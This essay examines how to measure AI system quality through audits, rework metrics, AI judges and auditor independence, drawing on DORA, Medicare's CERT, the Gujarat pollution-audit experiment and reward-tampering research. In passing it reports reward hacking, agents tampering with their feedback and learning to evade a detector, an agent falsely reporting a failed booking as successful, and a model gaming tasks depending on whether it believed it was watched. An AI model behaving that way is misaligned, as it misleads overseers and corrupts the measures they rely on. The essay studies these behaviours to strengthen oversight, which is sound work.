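In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. Some ensembles contained models that had differed since pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. These worked better than ensembles whose models differed only in their final training, though both kinds beat single models. Some reward hacking remained because every model in the ensemble made similar errors,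 as in the last row of the table.

Later research has reduced the computation ensembles need and made their designs more varied. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that one model with three separate scoring layers performed about as well as three full reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs in which one reward model contains several specialised parts, called experts. One such design weights its experts by the topic of the request and by ratings on several dimensions. These designs can represent people's preferences in more detail, but they generally need more computation to run.

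Some developers score answers against a rubric, a list of criteria such as accuracy, completeness and tone. The scores for these criteria aren't necessarily independent. If one model scores an answer on ten criteria and can't detect a wrong deadline, all ten scores have the same bias.

### Pairing speed with instability

DORA, a Google Cloud research programme that has studied software teams for more than a decade, measures both throughput (how quickly and how often a team releases changes) and instability (how often those releases go wrong). If only one were measured, a team could do well on throughput by releasing careless work, or on instability by releasing almost nothing.

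DORA has two measures of instability, the change fail rate and the rework rate. The change fail rate is the share of releases that need immediate intervention. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) defines the rework rate as the share of releases that are unplanned and happen because of an incident in live use. DORA asked survey respondents what percentage of releases in the past six months had been unplanned and made to fix a bug that users could see, and about 47% put the figure above 16%.

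The rework rate misses some rework because it counts a bug only if somebody notices it and the team releases the fix separately instead of in the next planned release. The rate also depends on how a team divides its work. Ten unplanned fixes among 100 releases give a rework rate of 10%. If the team splits the other 90 releases into 180 smaller ones, the rate falls to 5.3% with the same ten bugs. DORA recommends small releases for good reasons, such as easier recovery from failures, so a lower rate doesn't show that a team is gaming the measure.

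*A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* (Harvey, 2026) reports that DORA added the rework rate in 2024 because its researchers suspected that the change fail rate was acting as a proxy for rework. The analyst firm RedMonk calls the new measure a secondary proxy for instability. Using both measures should give a steadier estimate of recorded failures, but neither includes faults that nobody has found.

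A company that tracks only throughput and its programmers' opinions can miss a rise in failed releases, so it helps to measure instability too. In DORA's 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 people, those who had adopted AI more fully reported higher throughput but also higher instability. 59% of respondents thought AI had improved their code, and only 10% thought it had made it worse. DORA's findings a year earlier also linked AI adoption to higher instability, but with lower throughput.

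DORA checked whether AI adoption weakened the link between instability and harms such as burnout and poor product performance, and found no evidence that it did. This result does not support the argument some people make that instability matters less when teams can fix bugs quickly.

These findings come from people's own reports at one point in time, so they can't establish that AI caused the instability. A higher rate of recorded failures could also mean that teams noticed more of them. The survey is also rather old for this subject. In the summer of 2025, 61% of respondents had never used AI in a mode where it works largely unsupervised.

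More recent evidence is mixed. A 2026 DORA report, summarised by the Japanese technology site @IT in *「生成AIは失敗だった？」 コーディング／開発現場で生産性が下がる3つの理由* (2026), warns of an early fall in productivity as programmers spend more time checking AI-written code. CircleCI, which sells automated testing, analysed more than 22 million test and build runs from August 2026. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (2026), in its newsletter Confident Commit, reports that success rates for teams' main code had recovered from a five-year low, but that most teams were not delivering faster. The recovery is encouraging, although a run can succeed despite errors that the tests don't cover.

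### More targets and more choice

Each added measure can become another target. Atlassian, a software company, surveyed 1,155 developers and other individual staff and 405 managers in 2026. IT Masters Mag's *Atlassian* reports that 60% of the developers said their organisation treated AI use as a sign of productivity, and 41% said they sometimes used AI more than necessary because they felt it was expected. Only 42% of the managers said they had the right measures to tell real benefits from mere activity. Atlassian cautions that these are people's perceptions, not records of what they did.

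More measures also give a manager more chances to find a favorable one. Suppose a new version is no better than the old one, and each of five measures is independently as likely to rise as to fall by chance. At least one will rise 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵). If the noise is normal, reporting only the best of the five overstates the result by an average of 1.16 standard deviations. Averaging all five would reduce the noise to 0.45 standard deviations. The firm can prevent selective reporting by deciding how to combine the measures before anyone sees the results, and by reporting all of them.

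That rule doesn't remove a shared bias, so the choice of measures still matters. Harvey, in *DORA’s software delivery performance metrics*, warns against turning measures into goals or relying on a single one, and recommends several with "a healthy amount of tension between them". Throughput and instability have some of that tension, because rushing out careless releases raises throughput but also raises instability. Rework, complaints and ratings have very little, because all three improve when errors are harder to notice. A firm that already tracks those three would learn more from checking a random sample of passed items than from adding a fourth record of what users noticed.

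## Checking a random sample of results

A sampled audit is a careful check of randomly chosen outputs against the best available standard of correctness. At the contract firm, someone would open the original contract, find the cancellation deadline and compare it with the date in the database. The sample has to include items that passed without complaint, because the undetected errors are among them.

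### What a hundred checks can show

System B had a higher pass rate than system A, but 14.9% of its passed items were wrong (140 of 940), compared with 2.2% of A's (20 of 920). If the firm checks 100 randomly chosen passed items from each system, it will on average find about 2 errors from A and 15 from B.

Those counts will vary by chance. The standard error, which measures the typical size of that variation, is √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*) for a share *q* estimated from *n* checks. For the difference between the two systems it is

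√(0.022 × 0.978/100 + 0.149 × 0.851/100) ≈ 0.038

or 3.8 percentage points. The true difference is 12.7 points, about 3.3 standard errors, so the audit is very likely to show that A's passed work is better. With only 25 checks of each system, the difference would be about 1.7 standard errors, and the firm might well be unable to rule out chance.

The firm can also use the audit to estimate the detection rate. If 15 of B's 100 checked items are wrong, about 141 of all 940 passed items should be. Adding the 60 errors that people caught makes about 201, so people caught about 30% of them. This estimate is rough, because finding 15 errors in 100 checks is compatible with about 9% to 23% of passed items being wrong, which puts the detection rate between roughly 20% and 40%.

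The precision of an estimated error rate depends almost entirely on the number of checks. A hundred checks give nearly as precise an estimate for a million outputs as for a thousand, so auditing takes less work per output as volume grows. But high precision requires many more checks. Estimating an error rate near 10% to within three percentage points takes about 380 checks, and getting within one point takes about 3,460. At 20 minutes per check, that is roughly 130 and 1,150 hours of work, respectively.

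### Rare errors and costly ones

A random sample with no errors can come from a set of results that contains some. If 1% of items were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So after 300 checks without an error, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit after *n* error-free checks is about 3/*n*. After 40 error-free checks, the limit is about 7.5%. Showing that fewer than one item in 10,000 is wrong takes about 30,000 error-free checks.

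An audit of Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes, shows how uncertain an error rate can be when a sample contains few errors. KGOU's *Oklahoma reports one of the nation’s lowest Medicaid payment error rates* (2026) says auditors found one error in 288 fee-for-service claims. If this were a simple random sample, the true share of wrong claims could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 1.9%. The state reports that 0.15% of its Medicaid payments were improper, against a national average of 6.12%. Oklahoma's payments may well be unusually accurate, but one error is too few to estimate the rate as precisely as 0.15%.

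Severe errors may also be concentrated in a small part of the work. Suppose the firm has 10,000 contracts, and 200 of them are so large that one missed deadline would be a disaster. A simple random sample of 296 contracts would include about six large ones. Even if 6% of the large contracts had a wrong entry, the sample would have about a 69% chance of containing none of those errors.

The firm can instead use a stratified sample, which divides the contracts into groups and samples each group at its own rate. Here is an invented result with the same number of checks.

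| | Large contracts | Other contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 200 | 9,800 |
| Contracts checked | 100 | 196 |
| Chance of a check | 1 in 2 | 1 in 50 |
| Wrong contracts found | 6 | 4 |
| Estimated wrong contracts in the group | 12 | 200 |

Dividing the ten errors by the 296 checks gives an error rate of 3.4%. This is too high because the firm deliberately checked a larger share of the kind of contract that turned out to have more errors. To correct for this, the firm weights each error by one divided by the chance that it would check that contract. Six errors were in contracts with a 1 in 2 chance of being checked, and four were in contracts with a 1 in 50 chance. This gives an estimated 6 × 2 + 4 × 50 = 212 errors, or an error rate of 2.1%.

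The weighted estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over all possible samples. A wrong contract with a 1 in 50 chance of being checked adds 50 to the total one time in 50 and nothing otherwise, so on average it adds one. This works only if the firm knows each contract's chance of being checked and no contract has a chance of zero. The firm can also check a larger share of the contracts that look risky for other reasons, such as a doubtful result from an automatic check. The disadvantage is that errors in lightly sampled groups carry large weights, so one more error among the ordinary contracts would have added 50 to the estimated total.

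### Medicare's yearly audit

Traditional Medicare has had an audit of this kind since 1996. According to CMS, the Inspector General's office at first sampled about 6,000 claims, which was enough to estimate a national error rate but not separate rates by contractor or type of service. CMS took over in 2003 with a larger sample. In *Medicare Payment* (2006), GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, judged the method adequate for estimating a national error rate.

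The current version is the Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT) programme, which CMS's *Improper Payment Measurement in the Medicare Fee-for-Service (FFS) Program* describes. Each year it draws a random sample of about 37,500 claims, stratified by four claim types. The sample includes claims that Medicare's contractors denied as well as claims they paid. Reviewers request the medical records from whoever billed for the treatment. Nurses, doctors and specialists in billing codes then decide whether the contractor handled the claim correctly under Medicare's rules. Providers and patients can appeal, and the final appeal decisions count towards the improper payment rate. CMS weights the results to represent all claims.

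Hospice News' *Improper Fee-For-Service Medicare Payments Rise to $33B* (2026) reports the latest estimate, which is that 7.32% of payments, or $33.96 billion, were improper. This estimate is for fiscal year 2026 and is based on claims from July 2024 to June 2025. CMS's *Improper Payment Rates and Additional Data* gives the previous year's rate as 6.55%, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.9% to 7.2%. If the new estimate is about as precise, the rise is only about 1.6 standard errors, so chance could explain it. The fall from 12.09% in 2015 is much too large to be due to chance.

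Improper payment rates differ widely among the four types of claim. CMS's *Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT)* gives 2025 rates of 3.15% for inpatient hospital care and 24.12% for medical equipment and supplies. Hospitals still accounted for about twice as much money in improper payments ($4.61 billion against $2.27 billion), because Medicare pays them so much more. An agency that looked only at the overall rate would miss both the high rate for equipment and the large sum for hospitals.

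CMS also pays contractors to investigate suspicious claims and recover money. MedPAC (2026), the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, lists these targeted audits separately from CERT, which measures the error rate. Targeted audits may well find more errors per claim, but auditors pick those claims because they look wrong, so the results can't show how common errors are among other claims. The contract firm might likewise use targeted checks to find and correct errors, and a random sample to estimate how common they are.

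CERT measures whether payments met Medicare's rules, which is not quite the same as whether patients needed the care. If a provider sends no records by the deadline, the claim counts as an error. HHS's *2025 Medicare Fee-for-Service Supplemental Improper Payment Data* (2025) shows that the leading causes of error at skilled nursing facilities were mostly missing or inadequate documents. Some of those patients probably needed the care and received it. HHS also warns that the payments it counts as correct may include fraud that reviewers did not recognise. So the audit's standard is a proxy too, although a reviewed medical record is much better evidence than the absence of a complaint.

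ExecutiveGov's *Messick* reports that CMS awarded the company Serco a $109 million contract to support CERT. Even if the contract covered only one year, it would be about 0.3% of the improper payments estimated for 2026.

### Joining a cheap measure to a few careful checks

The estimate for system B combined a cheap record of every item with careful checks of a few. It started with recorded rework, 6% of all items, and added the errors that the record had missed, about 14%. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general version of this method:

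estimate = mean of the proxy over all cases + mean of (truth − proxy) over the audited cases

The first term is precise because it uses many cases, but it may be biased. The second term estimates and removes the bias. Angelopoulos and his co-authors showed how to calculate valid confidence intervals without any assumptions about the machine-learning system that supplies the proxy, though the audited cases must still be representative of the rest.

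The proxy is now often an AI judge, a language model that grades other systems' outputs. Suppose a judge marks 4% of 10,000 contract entries as wrong. People audit another 400 randomly chosen entries and find that 40 (10%) are wrong. The judge marks 18 (4.5%) of these 400 as wrong, including 16 of the real errors and two correct entries. The judge's estimate is therefore 5.5 percentage points too low on the audited entries, and adding this difference to the original 4% gives a combined estimate of 9.5%.

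The combined estimate is slightly below the 10% from the audit alone. The judge marked more entries as wrong in the audited sample than in the larger set, which suggests that the sample contained more errors than usual. The combined estimate has a standard error of about 1.26 points, compared with 1.5 for the audit alone. Without the judge, the firm would need about 570 audits for the same precision.

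Judging more entries would barely reduce the variance. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula for the variance as the sum of two parts. The first falls as the judge reads more cases. The second, which makes up about 98% of the total in this example, depends on the judge's errors and falls only as people audit more cases.

AI judges need this correction because their mistakes can be systematic. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) notes that the order and length of answers, and the model family that wrote them, can influence verdicts regardless of quality. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), researchers kept the answers fixed and changed only the examples they showed the judge. When most of the examples ended in acceptance, measured accuracy rose by 26.8 points on one benchmark, but the judge agreed with people no more than before. An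 equal skew towards rejection did not lower measured accuracy. Balancing the examples removed the inflation, but verdicts on individual answers remained unreliable, so the researchers still recommend checking them against people's judgments.

A poor judge can also add more noise than it removes. One solution is to multiply the proxy by a weight between 0 and 1 in both terms of the estimate. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that any fixed weight leaves the estimate unbiased, and that a suitable one makes it at least as precise as the audit alone. But the weight has to be estimated from data. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites a finding by Eyre and Madras that the method can do worse than ordinary statistics when people have checked very few cases. The paper's software requires at least 15 checked cases. In about 3.7 million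 simulated trials with no real effect, its corrected tests kept false alarms at the intended rate, even when the judge had several biases at once.

The correction also goes out of date. If the firm trains its system to score well with the judge, the share of entries marked wrong might fall from 4% to 1% with no change in the real error rate. Adding the old correction would then give an estimated error rate of 6.5%, when the real rate is still about 9.5%. The firm needs a new audit whenever the system changes.

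### Audits as a training signal

A developer can apply the same correction to the reward for each output. Suppose people audit each output with probability *p*. An unaudited output simply earns the proxy reward, while an audited one earns

proxy + (truth − proxy)/*p*

Since the second term appears only a fraction *p* of the time, the average reward equals the true reward. An error that the proxy misses has a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, so the reward given for it depends on whether anyone audits it.

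| Chance of an audit | Reward if audited | Reward if not audited | Average reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5% | −19 | 1 | 0 | 4.4 |
| 1% | −99 | 1 | 0 | 9.9 |

This would fix the refund example, in which the wrong answer drew fewer complaints. When only complaints count, the wrong answer earns an average of 0.97 and the right one 0.92. Audits, however rare, change those averages to 0 for the wrong answer and 1 for the right one.

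But when audits are rare, the rewards vary so much that training needs many more outputs. Estimating the average reward for one kind of undetected error with a standard error of 0.2 takes about 475 such errors if people audit 5% of outputs, and about 2,475 if they audit 1%. Either way, people have to audit about 24 or 25 of those errors, so auditing a smaller share saves little work. If an error occurs once in 10,000 outputs and people audit 1% of outputs, training gets one correction per million outputs.

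Developers sometimes cap extreme rewards to keep training stable, which would undo the correction. With 5% audits and a floor of −1, an error that only an audit would catch would receive an average reward of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.90, nearly as much as correct work.

These are calculations, not results from a training run. In the closest experiment, Wen and colleagues trained a control model on the true reward, which corresponds to auditing every result. If the auditors are human, however, training would also reward any output that deceives them. A developer should therefore keep some audits out of training, preferably ones done by different people with more time.

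### What auditors miss

Auditors miss some errors and also raise false alarms by rejecting correct work. False alarms matter most when real errors are rare. Suppose auditors catch 80% of the errors in the passed items and wrongly reject 2% of the correct ones. B's measured error rate would be 13.6% instead of 14.9%. A's would be 3.7% instead of 2.2%, and more than half of its apparent errors would be correct work. Strict reviewers can reject far more than 2% of correct work, as METR's maintainers did with human-written code that their projects had already merged. A second reviewer can reduce false alarms. The firm can also plant known errors to see how many the auditors find, although real errors may be harder to spot.

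Polished work can mislead an auditor who sees only the output. Bajaj discusses the New York lawyer who in 2023 filed a brief citing six court cases that ChatGPT had invented. The citations looked valid, so an auditor would have had to look up the cases to expose them. Someone auditing a contract entry likewise needs the contract, not the AI system's summary of it. The Post Office's checks on Horizon had the same weakness.

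Some work has no agreed right answer, or nobody has enough evidence to determine it. US payment rules have a category for cases where evidence is lacking, the "unknown payment", which HHS OIG defines as one that an agency can't classify as proper or improper because documents are missing or inadequate. A firm could report its error rate as a range to account for undecided items. If auditors find 10 wrong items in a sample of 100 and can't decide on another 8, the sample's error rate is between 10% and 18%. Where experts disagree about what good work is, as they might over the style of a program, the audit measures how well the work meets the chosen experts' standards.

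An audit can find a wrong deadline eleven months before it causes any loss, because the right date is already in the contract, but it can't yet check a result whose correctness depends on something that hasn't happened, such as whether a patient recovers without the treatment an insurer refused. Careful review also takes time. For example, CERT's 2026 rate covers no claims from the WISeR pilot, which began six months after the sampling period ended.

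A random sample loses much of its value if someone can predict it. If a vendor knows that the firm always checks the first 100 entries each month, it can have its best staff go over those entries and leave the rest alone. The audit would show excellent work, and weighting could not correct the result because the other entries had no chance of being checked. The firm should draw the sample after delivery and keep the selection secret until then. The AI system may also respond to predictable checks, because DeepSeek v4 Pro's willingness to game a task depended partly on what it believed about oversight. Secrecy is harder to maintain if the vendor appoints or pays the auditor.

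## Keeping measurement independent of the system measured

A vendor that hires its own auditor can replace one who finds too many errors. If the firm hires the auditor instead, the vendor loses that power, but this won't help if the vendor's software can delete error reports before the auditor sees them. Measurement independence has four parts, and a firm can have some without the others.

| Condition | How the contract firm could lose it |
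|---|---|
| The system can't alter the record | The vendor's software runs the screen where users report errors, and can close a report |
| The system can't choose which cases count | Entries that the system marks "uncertain" drop out of the error rate |
| The measurer doesn't share the system's blind spots | One AI model writes the entries and a copy of it reviews them |
| The system's owner doesn't pay or appoint the measurer | The vendor hires the auditor |

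Cursor's discarded tool calls, for example, took failures out of the count without changing any record.

### Who pays the auditor

The best field evidence on paying and appointing auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to file a yearly audit, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. An audit firm could serve a plant for no more than three consecutive years, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

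For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the audit rules for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeats.

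The researchers also had the colleges repeat auditors' readings at some plants still under the old rules. For particulate matter (dust and soot), auditors reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59%. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors reported about 85% of readings as legal, while the colleges found 56%.

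Under the new rules, this gap of 29 percentage points shrank by about 80%, to roughly five points. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. The same firm was 18 points less likely to report a legal reading at a plant under the new rules than at one under the old rules, so the reform did more than attract honest auditors.

The effect on pollution is less certain. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. A few very high readings at other plants account for part of this difference, and capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue that the extreme readings were real, because those plants had bad records. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three points, which could be chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, and the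 regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, mainly for them.

The experiment can't show how much each rule contributed, because every plant in the reformed group got the whole package. There were too few plants to test each rule separately, and some rules would probably do little alone. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors known to be lenient would still win business despite the repeat checks. Accuracy pay may have mattered, since auditors reported sharply more pollution when it began, but nobody randomised its timing.

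### From factories to AI vendors

An auditor of AI systems has the same incentive to please whoever pays, so a buyer has good reason to choose the auditor and pay a fee that doesn't depend on the findings. Other parts of the Gujarat result apply less well to AI audits. The Gujarat auditors could have found the right answer by taking the reading properly. Paying for accuracy may also make an auditor of contract entries look harder, but it can't help her see an error she doesn't know how to recognise.

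Repeat checks also work best when two competent people should get the same result, as with a cancellation deadline but not a program's style. Honest reports seem to have changed the plants' behaviour mainly where the penalties were severe. If a firm learns its vendor's true error rate but renews the contract on the same terms, the vendor has little reason to improve.

Even after the reform, plants agreed on the audit dates in advance, so they could have run their pollution controls harder on those days. Similarly, an AI system that can tell when someone is checking its work could work more carefully during checks than at other times.

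### Asking about an action the system didn't take

An AI system may also be able to interfere with its own feedback, for example by changing what a customer sees before they give a rating. Ordinary reinforcement learning scores the action the system took, so an action that raises its own score becomes more likely.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to break this connection. At each step, the system draws two actions independently from the same probability distribution. It carries out one and asks a supervisor about the other. Training then adjusts the probability of the action the supervisor judged. The supervisor has to consider long-term consequences, because the system looks no further ahead than the next approval.

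Suppose a system is equally likely to do its task, which deserves a score of 1, or to interfere with the scoring, which deserves 0. Interfering adds 10 to whatever score the system receives at that step.

| Action | Deserved score | Average score if the supervisor judges the action taken | Average score if the supervisor judges a separate action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the task | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Interfere | 0 | 10 | 5 |

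With ordinary feedback, interfering scores far higher than doing the task. When the action taken and the action judged are separate, the system still interferes half the time, but the extra 10 points are equally likely to go to either judged action. This adds 5 points to both averages, so doing the task keeps its one-point lead and training favours it.

More generally, let *δ*(*k*) be the deserved score of the judged action *k*, and let *c* be whatever the action taken adds. The average training step is then

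E[(*δ*(*k*) + *c*) ∇log *π*(*k*)] = E[*δ*(*k*) ∇log *π*(*k*)] + E[*c*] × E[∇log *π*(*k*)]

where *π*(*k*) is the probability of choosing *k* and ∇log *π*(*k*) is the direction of adjustment that makes *k* more likely. The two expectations in the last term separate because *c* and *k* are independent. The last expectation is always zero, since the probabilities must add up to 1 and raising some means lowering others. On average, interference therefore has no effect on what the system learns.

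The researchers tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The world stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards and a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
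| Approval of a separate action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards that the agent couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from using approval at all, and separating the actions brought tampering down to the level of the agent with secure rewards. The table gives the better of two versions of each approval method. In the other version, separation cut tampering from 26% to 12%. The detector caught every case of tampering by an agent that hadn't trained against it, but the agent that had trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

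The method depends on two strong assumptions. The supervisor must judge actions accurately, which the experiment ensured by taking the judgements from an agent trained on secure rewards. Interference must also raise the scores of all judged actions equally, an assumption Uesato and colleagues think is too strong for many real settings. For example, a support system that persuades customers that vague answers are good would raise the scores of vague answers in particular. The researchers suspect the method can still work if such actions are rare enough, but they did not prove it.

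*MONA* (2025) similarly requires that, when AI systems are trained on approval, the approval must not depend on observing what the action led to. The approval can come from people, a reward model or even a research project. The system may explain its action first, although the paper warns that this can make it easier to win approval for a bad action in a single step.

Rework figures can't meet that condition because they consist entirely of observed consequences. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, feedback improved when the judge learned how the purchase had turned out. Approving work in advance gives up that information to protect against tampering. This makes sense when the supervisor can recognise good work beforehand and the system could influence the outcome record, but less so when only the outcome would reveal a mistake.

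### Judges from the same family

If a firm uses an AI judge to check an AI system, the two may come from the same developer or even be the same model. A judge that gives high scores to answers from its own model family may be biased, but the answers may also be good. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) separates bias from quality by comparing the judge's scores with more trustworthy judgements of the same answers.

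In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) instead compared different judges on the same answers. They used four families of openly available models and collected 9,312 verdicts on pairs of answers. No judge graded its own answers, only those of another model in its family. They measured support for a family as the share of comparisons its answers won, counting a tie as half a win.

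| Family that wrote the answers | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% |

Every family did better with its own judge, by 6.7 points on average. A simpler test that measures how much each judge prefers its own family's answers to everyone else's would have made Qwen look very biased and Yi not biased at all, because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. The real advantage was about the same for both. Text from a judge's own family also tended to be more predictable to that judge, which may explain part of the preference.

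These were fairly old models, and the judges were unreliable in other ways. Swapping the order of the two answers changed the verdict in 55% of cases. The human ratings weren't a reliable standard either, since the two raters agreed on only two-thirds of the pairs they judged.

Other studies also find that judges favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models each ranked all eight models' answers to medical questions. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did, and even judges whose answers were among the weakest did this. But *Play Favorites* (2025) found almost no such bias in some older Claude models and the opposite bias in a small Llama model, so a firm should test the judge it plans to use.

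These studies measure favouritism, not whether a judge misses the same errors as the system it judges. A judge from another model family should reduce the favouritism, but it may still miss wrong deadlines.

### Judges that believe the summary

An AI judge can also mistake a confident report for completed work. Greenblatt similarly found that write-ups sometimes misled AI reviewers. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tried to book a flight. The booking tool rejected the payment, but the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded, and a judge with general instructions passed the attempt.

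The researchers tried to improve the judge by having a model rewrite its instructions after seeing the judge's mistakes and the true results. They then tested both versions on 62 new customer-service tasks, of which the agent had failed 52. The judge wrongly passed nine of those failures with the original instructions and six with the new ones. That is a third fewer, though Quinn and colleagues call it roughly half as many. The reduction amounts to only three cases, and the overall difference between the two versions was not statistically significant.

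Both versions of the judge also recognised only two of the ten successes. A judge that failed every attempt would have been right 84% of the time, compared with 77% for the improved version. The agent and the judge were the same small model, so the study can't show what a more independent judge would have done. On a second set of shopping tasks, wrong passes fell only from 23 to 22 out of 47.

This weakly supports the idea that judges do better when their instructions come from real results. Giving the judge four solved examples instead made it worse, with 17 wrong passes. A reference answer doesn't remove a judge's bias toward its own output either. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), all the judges of combined image and text tasks showed this bias with or without one. A more direct remedy is to let the judge look up the booking in the airline's database, provided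 the agent can't write a false booking there.

### Paying for customers who don't come back

Intercom sells Fin, an AI agent that answers customers' questions, and charges for each conversation Fin resolves. Intercom's *Autonomous Resolution* distinguishes a "hard" resolution, which usually requires the customer to confirm that the problem is solved, from a "soft" one, which occurs "when the customer exits the conversation without asking for more help".

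Intercom said at a product event that it wouldn't charge if a member of the client's staff replied after Fin. It corrected this in a reply to bosbeest in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a thread on the company's forum. Intercom charges when the customer "gets an answer and doesn't ask for further help", even if one of the client's staff then steps in to fix the answer. Confirmation can also be weak evidence. In *Is there a way to make FIN AI to not abruptly close*, Intercom's support staff explain that a reply such as "ok thanks" can count as a confirmed resolution.

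There is a reasonable case for counting a customer's silence as a resolution. Many satisfied customers leave without saying so, and a seller paid only for explicit confirmations would earn nothing for much of its good work. The buyer also avoids paying for obvious failures. Intercom's *Deploy Fin AI Agent over chat* says there is no charge if someone asks for more help or for the team. A commenter in bosbeest's other thread, *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*, says that silence has to last 24 hours before it counts.

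A forum user describes a further safeguard in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026). Intercom cancels the charge if the customer later reopens the same conversation, even in another billing period. But the user points out that this misses customers who email or phone instead.

| What happened | Conversations | Charges |
|---|---|---|
| Fin solved the problem | 600 | 600 |
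| The customer asked for a person | 150 | 0 |
| The customer left, then reopened the chat | 50 | 0 |
| The customer left, then emailed or phoned | 100 | 100 |
| The customer left and gave up | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 |

A quarter of the charges are for failures. In *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution* (2026), another user asked Intercom to report how often customers contact support again after an assumed resolution, and the company has marked the request as released. If such a figure covered email and phone, it would reveal half of the failures in the table, but the customers who gave up would still count as successes.

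Forum posts can't show how many real charges are for failures, and nothing here suggests that Intercom trains Fin to make customers give up. But the seller keeps the record in its own software, decides what counts as resolved, and earns the fee. A buyer can restore some independence by contacting a random sample of the "resolved" customers itself and asking whether their problem went away.

### What outsiders cost

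Independent checkers often know less about the work than the people they check. Suppose the vendor's staff would notice 80% of the errors in a set of contracts, and an outsider would notice and report 60%. If the staff report only half of what they notice, the firm would learn of 40% of the errors by relying on them, fewer than it would learn of from the outsider. The staff are the better source only if they report more than three-quarters of what they notice. Independence is therefore most useful where people have strong reasons to hide errors and an outsider can learn the work quickly.

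In some fields, auditors can take years to learn the system they measure. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor has to get to know a client's books. But a long relationship gives the auditor and client more time to start colluding, and the researchers warn that even the people who repeated the readings might eventually collude with the auditors. They estimate that the reform costs about $1,300 per plant and brings a benefit of about $7,300, though the benefit figure relies on rough estimates of the harm from pollution.

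Outsiders may also see less, because a firm may not want to show them its contracts and a vendor may refuse to reveal how its system works. With decoupled approval, the supervisor has to judge actions whose results nobody will observe, and people's judgements are expensive to collect.

A firm could let the vendor's staff check most entries and have someone else recheck a random share, much as the Gujarat auditors did the routine work and the colleges repeated a fifth of it. Delay is harder to fix. The typical repeat reading in Gujarat came ten days after the original. If a developer retrains its model every five hours, as Cursor does, the model would go through 48 versions in that time.
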